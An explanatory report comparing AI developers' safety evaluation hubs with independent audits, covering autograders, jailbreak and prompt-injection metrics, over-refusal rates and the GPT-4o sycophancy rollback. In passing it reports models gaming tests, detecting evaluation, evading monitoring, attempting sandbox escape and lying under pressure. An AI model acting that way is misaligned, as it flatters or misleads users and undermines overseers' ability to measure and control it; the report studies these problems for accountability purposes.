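# Safety evaluation hubs published by AI developers, compared with third-party audits

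## What counts as an evaluation, a self-report and an audit

Companies that build large AI models test them for safety, and some post the results on a public web page called a *safety evaluation hub*. The developer chooses the tests, runs them on its own models and reports the scores. OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub in May 2025, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, keeps a Transparency Hub. In an *audit*, an independent, qualified party checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, using material that the public cannot see, and reports a conclusion. An audit costs more than a hub and requires the company to open its files.

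### From a prompt to a published percentage

A developer might test a chatbot with 1,000 harmful requests, including requests for help with fraud, abuse aimed at an ethnic group, and instructions for a weapon. A script sends the requests to the model one at a time and stores the answers. Reading them all by hand after every change to the model would be slow, so a second program, the *autograder*, scores them. The autograder is usually another language model. It receives the request, the answer and a rubric (a written scheme of what counts as a violation) and labels the answer unsafe or not unsafe. If it labels 40 answers unsafe, the developer divides the other 960 by 1,000 and publishes a score of 0.960, or 96%.

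OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports not_unsafe, the share of answers that broke no content policy, for eight categories of request. The model scored 0.957 on non-violent illicit behaviour and 0.703 on gore. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) pairs not_unsafe with a check that the model still helps with harmless requests. This is sensible because a model that refused everything would get a perfect not_unsafe score.

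Suppose that human experts read all 1,000 answers in the invented test and find that 4 of the 40 "unsafe" answers were harmless and that the autograder passed 24 harmful ones. There were then 36 + 24 = 60 true failures, so the score should have been 94%, and the failure rate is 6% rather than the published 4%. For 960 passes out of 1,000, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. The resulting interval runs from 94.8% to 97.2% and misses the true score, because the calculation covers chance in the sample of prompts but assumes the autograder's labels are correct.

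This is why *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It mainly concerns tests of what models can do, not what they refuse to do, but both kinds of test have the same problem.

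An evaluation score depends as much on the choice of prompts as on the grading. OpenAI built the GPT-5.5 Instant test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and ran it without the extra safeguards used in the finished product. A score of 0.703 on gore therefore does not mean that three in ten ordinary requests for gore produce a violation in ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, but a reader who sees only the score would miss that warning.

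### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit

Running the 1,000 prompts is an *evaluation*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. The paper proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies, and several of its 48 authors have a stake in the proposal because they work at bodies that carry out outside assessments, but it uses terms carefully. Usage elsewhere is looser, and some people call a single set of test questions a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole exercise.

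*Verification* means checking whether one specific claim is true. In the example, an outsider would obtain the stored answers, score a sample by hand and determine whether 0.960 is right.

*Assessment* is the umbrella term. For Brundage and colleagues, it covers evaluation, verification or both, at any depth and from public or private information. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses the terms slightly differently. It defines an evaluation as a particular test and an assessment as the wider judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim, which may rest on documents and interviews as well as scores. This distinction helps prevent the common mistake of treating a score as a judgement about safety. The figure 0.960 does not settle whether the model is safe enough to release, because somebody still has to judge how much damage 40 bad answers,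 or 60, could do.

Brundage and colleagues define an *audit* as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. *Assurance* here means the justified confidence that an examination gives to people who cannot see the evidence themselves. For the most advanced AI developers, Brundage and colleagues also require the examiner to be a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information. They grade audits on a four-level scale of assurance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) also requires an audit to end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, on which others can act.

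An auditor of the hypothetical developer would re-score answers and also ask for a list of every safety test the company ran on the model. The auditor would then interview the people who approved the release, compare what they did with the company's written policy, and sign a conclusion.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes testing, which produces evidence about what a model does, from auditing and certification, which check an existing claim or the person making it. An auditor therefore needs something to check. If a company claims only that it thought about safety before release, confirming the claim is of little use. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also measure companies against outside standards, and they treat public disclosure as the baseline on which auditing builds.

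### Who does the work, and on what terms

The phrase "third party" causes confusion because it means different things in algorithm auditing and in product standards. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, sorts audits into first-party (the company's own staff), second-party (contractors) and third-party (outsiders with no contractual relationship to the company). Electropedia, an online vocabulary of electrotechnical standards, defines a *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) as a check by somebody with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer, and a *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) as a check by a body independent of both the supplier and the users. A laboratory that a developer hires to test its model is therefore a second party under the 2022 scheme but may well be a third party under Electropedia's definition.

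*First-party* work is done by the developer itself. *Commissioned* work is done by an outside body under an agreement that leaves the developer some control over scope, timing or publication. *Independent* work is done by an outside body that decides for itself what to examine and publish, and has no stake in the result. Independent work can still involve a contract, since hardly any company will show confidential files to outsiders without one, but the contract must not give the developer that kind of control.

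OpenAI's external testing is a borderline case because outside teams do serious work, but OpenAI commissions it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes teams that apply their own methods to unreleased models, in some cases with access to the models' reasoning traces. OpenAI offers all of them payment, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the findings. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers want such testing because it can confirm safety claims, bring in a separate method and add expertise.

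Loose use of the word "audit" has already caused a dispute in the older field of hiring software. Two researchers, Wilson and Mislove, audited the screening company pymetrics under contract, examining its code and testing it on deliberately biased data. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, members of the research community then criticised the company in an open letter for marketing the result as a "third-party audit" even though it had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. ProPublica, by contrast, had no contract with the vendor when it investigated a tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. It showed that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The 2024 framework would not count an outside test like ProPublica's as an audit, because its definition requires formal access to the system.

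The two cases illustrate a trade-off that Brundage and colleagues describe. Company staff have the necessary access but lack credibility because they have an interest in the result, while outsiders who may be credible often don't have that access. Most governments outside the largest AI powers have so far accepted companies' own assessments. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in the twenty jurisdictions of the *Mapping* study, 90 involve self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some provisions counted in both groups.

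### Hubs and system cards

A *self-report* is anything that a developer publishes about its own models, including a hub. The older form is the *system card*, which some developers call a model card. Developers publish it with a model to describe that model's tests, risks and safeguards at launch. A hub shows several models side by side, and the developer can revise it afterwards. OpenAI drew this distinction when it opened its hub, and added that the hub held only a subset of its safety tests and that people should read it alongside the system cards.

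The boundary has since become less clear. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page collected system cards and their later addenda, including an October 2026 update to the GPT-6 Luna card. System cards often quote outside testers, which hubs need not do, but the developer decides what goes into both.

### What it would take for a hub to replace an audit

A hub can *substitute* for an audit only if a sceptical reader could make the same decision with the same confidence from either. The reader has to be sceptical because someone who already trusts the company doesn't need an audit. The result also depends on the decision, since a page of scores might be enough for choosing a homework helper but not nearly enough for insuring a hospital. A hub that fails this test can still be well worth publishing.

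A reader can put the same four questions to a hub and to an audit report:

- Is the figure correct?
- Does the document include the unfavourable results?
- Does the test bear on the risk that matters?
- Is the result still true of the system in use?

A correct score requires more than sound arithmetic and grading, because models can also earn points through shortcuts. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a set reliability. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers disqualified successes that the model had obtained by exploiting the test.

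Omission is harder to catch because every published figure can still be correct. Suppose the invented developer has five sets of 1,000 prompts, scores 96% on four of them and 71% on the fifth, and publishes only the four. An outsider who re-scored all 4,000 published answers would confirm every published figure, though the average over the five sets is 91%. Brundage and colleagues call the difficulty of establishing that nothing material is missing the *completeness problem*, and regard it as the main challenge for the most thorough audits.

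A correct and complete set of scores may still measure the wrong thing. If the 1,000 requests are single messages and real attackers try repeatedly over long conversations, a score of 96% is weak evidence of how the model would respond to them. Results can also depend on how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) the test allows. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a test of hacking ability from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance rose by up to 59%. Some models also appear to detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found moderate or stronger signs of this in 52% of the samples from one condition of a GPT-5.5 test, which makes good behaviour there harder to interpret.

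Evaluation results can go out of date because developers keep changing models after release. OpenAI cautions that its scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from the values at launch. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can also become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which it holds. A hub has an advantage here if the developer keeps it updated.

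### Who relies on the answers

An individual user has to decide whether to trust a chatbot with a medical question or a teenager in distress. That user will not study a methodology and needs a short, current statement about the product itself, including its safeguards.

A business customer may later have to defend its choice of which model to license and what to let it do. The legal standard of care for deploying AI is unsettled, so a firm can make a reasonable decision today and still face a negligence claim if something goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues see helping with this defence as one of the main commercial uses of an audit, because the firm can show that it relied on a recognised outside examination rather than the seller's own figures.

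Insurers must decide whether to cover AI-related harm and at what price, and some currently exclude it. They need verified data in a standard form to tell careful developers from careless ones that make similar claims. Regulators must decide whether a developer has complied with the law or its own published policy, and whether to step in. Test scores alone are rarely enough to judge compliance, because it also depends on what people in the company did.

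Researchers want to know whether a result holds up and whether they can build on it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, asks evaluators to give enough detail for others to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, to repeat it. For the invented example, that would mean sharing the prompts, the rubric, the model version and the stored answers. However, later models may train on published prompts and score higher than they would on questions they had never seen.

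## OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub and what its scores measure

OpenAI opened its hub on 14 May 2025, after a month of complaints that it tested its models in a hurry and published too little about the results. In April the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to examine its models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that testing GPT-4 had taken six months. Also in April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. The security company SplxAI found that model three times more likely than its predecessor to allow deliberate misuse, CyberScoop reported.

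There was also an argument about o1, an earlier model, because OpenAI had run its severe-risk tests on near-final versions and not on the version it released. NBC Miami's *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the last changes were too small to need new tests but admitted that the company had missed a chance to explain this.

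The hub partly filled the gap in reporting. OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on the day the hub opened, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* could take the model's safety scores from the new page. The hub did not address the complaint about hurried testing, because scores don't show how long testers had to look for problems.

### The fault that OpenAI's tests missed

About two weeks before the hub opened, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation),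 and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to training. OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to favor answers that score well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes that had each looked like an improvement, weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

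The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on prepared tests of maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, which was the problem with this update, although its researchers were working on related issues such as emotional reliance. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. Only some of the staff who spent time talking to the model had doubts, and they could say little more than that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the good test and trial results, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

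None of the hub's four families of tests measured sycophancy either, and a flattering reply to an ordinary message would normally pass a test for forbidden content. If the hub had existed in April, the faulty update could well have scored as high as the version it replaced.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, and it published scores in the *GPT-5 System Card* in August 2025. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the two main GPT-5 models scored 0.052 and 0.040. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so some of that gain may only reflect training for this kind of test. Early trials with real users are better evidence. In those trials, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

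### Four families of tests

To test for disallowed content, OpenAI sends a model requests for things its policies forbid, such as hateful material or advice on crime. The requests come in a standard set and a harder "challenge" set. An autograder checks whether the answers are safe, a measure called *not_unsafe*. Another measure, *not_overrefuse*, is the share of harmless requests on dangerous-sounding subjects that the model agrees to help with. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which reports many of the same tests as the hub, gives an example of such a harmless request: a user wants "How do I build a bomb?" translated into Spanish.

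According to eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is Making AI Models More* (2025), most models on the hub scored 0.99 on not_unsafe at launch, while scores on not_overrefuse ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. A model that scored 0.65 refused 35% of the harmless requests in the test. The standard set at launch therefore distinguished OpenAI's models mainly by their needless refusals and hardly at all by their unsafe answers.

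*Jailbreaks* are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, for instance by putting a forbidden request inside a role-play. The hub used two sets of jailbreaks, one written by human testers and one from StrongReject, an academic benchmark of known techniques. For StrongReject, it reported *goodness@0.1*, which OpenAI defines as the model's safety against the most effective 10% of techniques for each prompt.

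Suppose a tester tries 20 techniques on one forbidden request and 2 of them work. The model's average score is 18 / 20 = 0.9. Goodness@0.1 averages only the most effective tenth of the techniques, which here are the 2 that worked, so it is (0 + 0) / 2 = 0. If only one technique had worked, the average would be 0.95 and goodness@0.1 would be (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5. The overall score combines the results for all the prompts.

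This measure is harsh, which suits the problem because an attacker who can try all 20 techniques needs only one to work. However, it doesn't distinguish a model that fails against 2 of the 20 techniques from one that fails against all 20, because both score 0.

The choice of measure greatly affects the scores. On StrongReject, o3 scored 0.97 in the system card, which used not_unsafe, the plain average. On the hub, which used goodness@0.1, no model scored above 0.85 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.23. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 against the human-written jailbreaks, but the system card scored those by the plain average, and if the hub did the same, part of the gap between 0.23 and 0.96 comes from the difference in measures. The scores therefore don't establish eWEEK's conclusion that OpenAI's models resist manual attacks better than automated ones, or VentureBeat's reading of the 0.96 as a sign of sturdier safety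 in everyday use.

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The hub tested for hallucinations with SimpleQA, a public set of four thousand short factual questions, and PersonQA, a set of questions about people. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines *accuracy* as how often the model answers correctly and *hallucination rate* as how often it answers incorrectly. These definitions suggest that both scores are shares of all the questions. If so, they may add up to less than 1, because a model can also decline to answer.

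The GPT-5 card shows why a reader needs both the accuracy and the hallucination rate. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate than its predecessor, o4-mini (0.22 against 0.24), but hallucinated much less often (0.26 against 0.75). The newer model usually declined to answer when it did not know, leaving about half of all the questions unanswered, while o4-mini nearly always guessed. On PersonQA, by contrast, o3 was more accurate than the older o1 (0.59 against 0.47) but hallucinated twice as often (0.33 against 0.16), which OpenAI attributed to o3 making more claims overall.

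The last family of evaluations tests the *instruction hierarchy*, the order of priority a model should follow when its instructions conflict. System messages come first, then messages from the developer of the app the model runs in, then messages from the user. Some prompts simply put one kind of message in conflict with another. In others, the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, and the user tries to trick it into doing so. Others require the model to protect a password. The score is the share of cases in which the model obeys the higher-priority message.

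These scores matter most to businesses that build on the models, and some were low. At least one model followed the developer over the user in only 15% of conflicts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 when system and user messages conflicted, so the user could override the system message in about three conflicts out of ten.

The table lists the GPT-4.1 scores that VentureBeat copied from the hub, the ranges eWEEK gave for all the models on the hub, and the scores for three models in OpenAI's April 2025 card.

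| Test and measure | GPT-4.1, hub | All models, hub | o3, card | o4-mini, card | o1, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge set, not_unsafe | 0.86 | – | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Harmless requests, not_overrefuse | – | 0.65–0.80 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 0.96 | 0.90–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| StrongReject, goodness@0.1 | 0.23 | 0.23–0.85 | – | – | – |
| StrongReject, not_unsafe | – | – | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
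| SimpleQA, accuracy | 0.40 | 0.09–0.59 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| SimpleQA, hallucination rate | – | 0.41–0.86 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| PersonQA, accuracy | 0.63 | 0.17–0.70 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| PersonQA, hallucination rate | – | 0.13–0.52 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| System over user | 0.71 | 0.50–0.85 | – | – | – |
| Developer over user | – | 0.15–0.77 | – | – | – |
| System over developer | – | 0.55–0.93 | – | – | – |

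The scores in the second row appear inconsistent. In April, o3 scored 0.84 on not_overrefuse. A month later, o3 was on the hub, but eWEEK reported that the best score there was 0.80, from o3-mini. Either OpenAI had changed the model, the prompts or the grader in between, or eWEEK misread the page. The hub's text does not explain the difference.

### What the hub leaves out

OpenAI described these figures as a snapshot and a subset of its safety tests. They cover only text conversations, and the hallucination scores come from models that could not browse the web, which would probably have helped them. The o3 and o4-mini card also includes tests with images, such as whether a model refuses to identify a person from a photograph, where o4-mini scored 0.88 against adversarial prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* objected that OpenAI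 both runs the tests and picks the results to publish, so nothing guarantees that the public will hear of every problem. OpenAI's warnings are candid, but they don't answer that objection because readers still can't tell how OpenAI chose the subset.

The hub's largest omission is severe risk. OpenAI handles this under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. When the hub opened, the framework tracked three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The hub mostly measures how a model responds to requests, whereas Preparedness tests measure what it is able to do, so a high score on them indicates greater risk.

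OpenAI runs the two kinds of test at different reasoning settings. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update that August, reports that OpenAI ran the content tests at the lowest setting, because most people use the model that way, and the capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do.

The same card shows how OpenAI reached its Preparedness rating for biology. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create a known severe threat. The updated GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded OpenAI's indicative level on three of four tests of laboratory know-how. It did not exceed the level on either of two tests for the "Critical" rating, which concerns novel threats or carrying out the whole process without human help. OpenAI rated it High and applied extra safeguards. A model with that rating can still score 0.99 on not_unsafe, because it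 may refuse almost every harmful request yet give dangerous help to anyone who gets around the refusals.

The gap has grown more important since May 2025, when OpenAI's newest models, o3 and o4-mini, reached the High level in none of the three areas. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that September with GPT-6 Astra, says this model reached Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI's testers told the model to evade the company's monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Neither finding would show up in any of the hub's four families of tests, so a regulator or an insurer worried about a catastrophe would learn very little from those tests.

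### How the tests changed

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that the standard set for disallowed content was relatively saturated and no longer gave a useful signal, and that it would soon stop publishing it. OpenAI designed the replacement, Production Benchmarks, to be difficult. It consists of conversations modelled on real ChatGPT use, in several languages and with many turns.

For hateful content that includes threats, o4-mini scored 0.99 on the standard set, 0.82 on the challenge set and 0.724 on Production Benchmarks. Most of the drop probably comes from the harder questions, but someone who saw only the first and last scores might think the model had become much worse between April and August.

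OpenAI has also tried to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company took anonymised conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the last reply again, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with the harassment policy. On Production Benchmarks, the same model scored 0.790 for harassment, according to OpenAI's full version of the card. The second failure rate (21%) is about 450 times the first (0.0466%). Both can be right, because the first estimates how often harassment turns up in everyday traffic, while the second measures how well the model handles cases that OpenAI picked because earlier models had handled them badly. The hub had no measure of the first kind at launch, though an ordinary user would probably find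 it more useful.

OpenAI also replaced its other tests. The GPT-5 card still used StrongReject but scored it with not_unsafe instead of the harsher goodness@0.1. In March 2026 OpenAI dropped StrongReject for a harder test in which an attacker adapts over a long conversation, and it now reports how often the model resists in the worst case. By August 2026 it had replaced SimpleQA and PersonQA in its hallucination tests with three new sets of prompts, including one of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Recent cards test for *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads. OpenAI took the prompt-injection tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking from the same data it had used in training, and it says that they do not show how the model would deal with new attacks.

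Some of the new tests cover problems related to the sycophancy failure. OpenAI added evaluation sets on sensitive conversations after an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, and later cards include tests that simulate long exchanges about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. In the August 2026 card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the self-harm test, although it saw no increase in bad answers in trials with real users.

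OpenAI also removes tests that it considers faulty. GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than an earlier model on two groups of tests that measure whether a monitoring program can spot misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reviewed the cases, concluded that faulty grading probably caused much of the drop, and announced that it would leave both groups out of future system cards until it had fixed them. That decision may be right, and OpenAI disclosed it, but outsiders can't verify the explanation without the transcripts.

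All this makes it hard to follow safety over time, one of the hub's stated purposes. The August 2026 card says that policies, graders and datasets keep changing, and that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those from earlier cards unless they appear in the same table. Even the same model's score on the same test can change. In April 2025 OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 0.48 for o4-mini on PersonQA, and that August it reported 0.361, with accuracy unchanged at 0.36. The model may have started declining more questions, or the test may have changed.

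System cards avoid the problem by reporting results for the new model and one or two predecessors on the same version of a test. Readers can compare the models within a card, but they can't safely combine comparisons from different cards. Developers could solve this by running every current model on every new version of a test and keeping the old results on their hubs.

### Did OpenAI keep the hub up to date?

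OpenAI said at launch that it would update the hub periodically. A copy saved in February 2026 is still marked "Last updated: May 14, 2025", which would mean the hub had not changed in nine months. However, that copy comes from a mirror, and there are two reasons to doubt the date.

Someone seems to have edited the hub page after 20 May 2025 without changing its date. Seminar slides from Seoul National University, dated that day, call the first family of tests "Harmful content", as does *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), a launch-day report on Investing.com. The mirror of the page uses the heading "Disallowed content" instead. *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, an undated tutorial by an outsider, lists Production Benchmarks among the hub's tests and says that the page described the standard set as largely saturated. The tutorial is a weak source,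 but these details are unlikely to have been invented. OpenAI was still calling Production Benchmarks new in August 2025, so if the tutorial is accurate, OpenAI added material to the hub some time after the launch.

OpenAI's own documents only partly settle the hub's status. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (October 2025) lists the hub among OpenAI's transparency tools and links to it, so OpenAI had not disowned it by then. By September 2026, according to the change tracker ConductAtlas, OpenAI's main safety page was directing readers to "the deployment safety hub", meaning the Deployment safety site that collects the system cards. In November 2026, that site's front page had no table of scores across models and did not mention the older hub.

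Most likely, OpenAI revised the Safety Evaluations Hub at least once and then let the Deployment safety site take over its role. The available evidence does not show whether OpenAI formally closed the hub or when it last changed the scores. The launch scores are mostly of historical interest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use them in their own products.

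## Voluntary safety reporting by other AI developers

Anthropic opened its Transparency Hub on 27 February 2025, eleven weeks before OpenAI's hub, and was still adding models to it in October 2026. In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2025) complained that AI companies were expected to produce different documents for different transparency initiatives and voluntary commitments, and said the hub would meet these requests in one place. That may be why it covers more topics than OpenAI's hub did. One page summarises safety tests for each Claude model, and another gives the numbers of banned accounts and reports of abuse. A third lists what Anthropic has done about its voluntary commitments.

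### Different tests for different models

OpenAI's hub applied the same families of tests across its models. Anthropic's *Model Report* (2026) covers different tests for different models, as the entries for the three Claude 5.5 models show. Its entries are closer to short essays. Each gives a release date, a few general sentences on training data and summaries of some of the model's safety tests, and refers readers to the system card for the rest.

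The Sonnet 5.5 entry features political even-handedness and honesty. To test even-handedness, Anthropic gives the model 1,350 paired prompts that span 150 political topics. The two prompts in a pair make matching requests from opposing political positions, such as a Democratic and a Republican case on healthcare. Another Claude model grades whether the two answers match in depth and quality. Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% through the API (the service developers use to build Claude into their own products), compared with 86.2% for Sonnet 5. However, it acknowledged other points of view slightly less often, in 41.4% of cases compared with 45.7%. To test honesty, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had an AI model look for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5 on seven of the eight.

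Haiku 5.5 is a small, cheap model, and its entry features elections and *agents*, which are models that take actions such as running code or using websites. Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests and refused one of the 300 legitimate ones (0.33%). In longer conversations with a second AI model playing a user who tries to wear Claude down, it behaved appropriately throughout 99% of conversations on the API, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5. As a coding agent, it refused 84.3% of harmful requests, up from 66.6%.

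The Opus 5.5 entry covers conversations about disordered eating, in which the model gave harmless answers on the API slightly less often than its predecessor (95.64% against 96.89%). It also reports that the model tried to get out of a *sandbox*, the walled-off computer environment in which an agent works, in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts low in severity. The entry doesn't cover politics or elections.

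A charity choosing among these three models for a voter-information service would therefore find an election score for only one of them. An eating-disorder clinic would also find a relevant score for only one, a different model.

Most entries cover severe risks, which OpenAI's hub left out. Anthropic assesses these risks under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It assumes that any of the three 5.5 models could be of real help to someone with modest technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, so it adds automated filters. Anthropic also discloses in the entries that in August 2026 it raised its estimate of the risk posed by models behaving in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity testing made it less certain.

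Some of these judgements come with a number and a threshold, which makes them easier to question. On a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, Opus 5.5 scored 55.8%, well below the 85% that Anthropic would expect of a model able to replace its research staff. Anthropic chose both the test and the threshold, but readers can still compare the score with the threshold.

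The same entry adds that outside testing by METR produced consistent findings, though this is weaker support than it sounds. METR (2026) had API access for ten business days under an unpaid agreement, called its evaluation preliminary, and said it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

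### Results that appear only in the system cards

The system cards do cover the missing subjects. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, the day it released the model. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on elections, though within the margin of error, and was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. The two models had comparable results on child safety.

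The card also includes unfavorable results that the hub's Opus 5.5 entry omits. In long conversations, the model got worse at handling requests about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in that comparison. Part of this appears instead in the hub's entry for Haiku 5.5, a cheaper and less powerful Anthropic model. That entry gives refusal rates on harmful coding requests of 81.0% for Opus 5.5, 84.3% for Haiku 5.5 and 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5.

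Haiku 5.5's entry has gaps too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's evaluations, Haiku 5.5 got worse on long conversations about weapons when tested through the API without a system prompt. Anthropic also found remaining weaknesses in conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and advised developers to add their own safeguards. The hub's summary omits all of this, although developers building on the API need to know it. The summary also omits some favorable results. With the system prompt for Anthropic's own app, Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests, and its needless refusals fell from 3.05% to 0.82%.

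The entry for Fable 5.1 can mislead in another way, because it includes only the more favourable of two findings about honesty. The hub describes the model as somewhat more honest than earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, calls it "less honest under pressure than recent Claude models", because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges them to be low-harm. Both statements can be true, since the first comes from Anthropic's automated audit, which looks at behaviour across many simulated situations, and the second concerns models under direct pressure to lie.

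Anthropic's page includes some unflattering results. The Sonnet 5.5 entry reports that the model did worse than Sonnet 5 on MASK, a public test of whether a model will say something it believes to be false when pressed. The Opus 5.5 entry describes the model commenting on whether a user's waist was slim enough for modelling. But the page gives no rule for choosing its "accessible highlights", so readers can't tell whether a subject is missing because the result was bad, because it was dull or because there was no room.

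### Comparing Claude models over time

Changing the featured tests makes it hard to track a single property across models. The hub's entry for Sonnet 5 gives a lying rate of 3.1% on MASK, the lowest of the models compared. The entry for Sonnet 5.5, published about three months later, states that the newer model did worse but not by how much.

The problem is larger over longer periods. Anthropic's *Model Report* (2025), the June 2025 version of the page, reported a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The autumn 2026 entries describe this risk almost entirely in words. The Sonnet 5.5 entry reports that three automated tests gave results close to those of Opus 5.5, but it doesn't include the scores.

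Measures also change over time. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 prevented 89% of prompt injections with its extra safeguards on. In 2026, it instead reported the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts with those safeguards off, which was 1.0% for Opus 5.5. A higher number is better only on the first measure, and the two tests used different attacks.

Attack success rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the hub's entry for Opus 5, a single attack on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds 3.1% of the time, but an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 20.0% of the time. For Opus 5 the figures are 0.2% and 2.0%. If attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate for GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 38% (1 − 0.969¹⁵). That is nearly twice the measured rate, presumably because attacks succeed easily on some tasks and always fail on others. A developer that published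 only the single-attempt figure would be reporting accurately but would make its model look much safer against a persistent attacker than it is.

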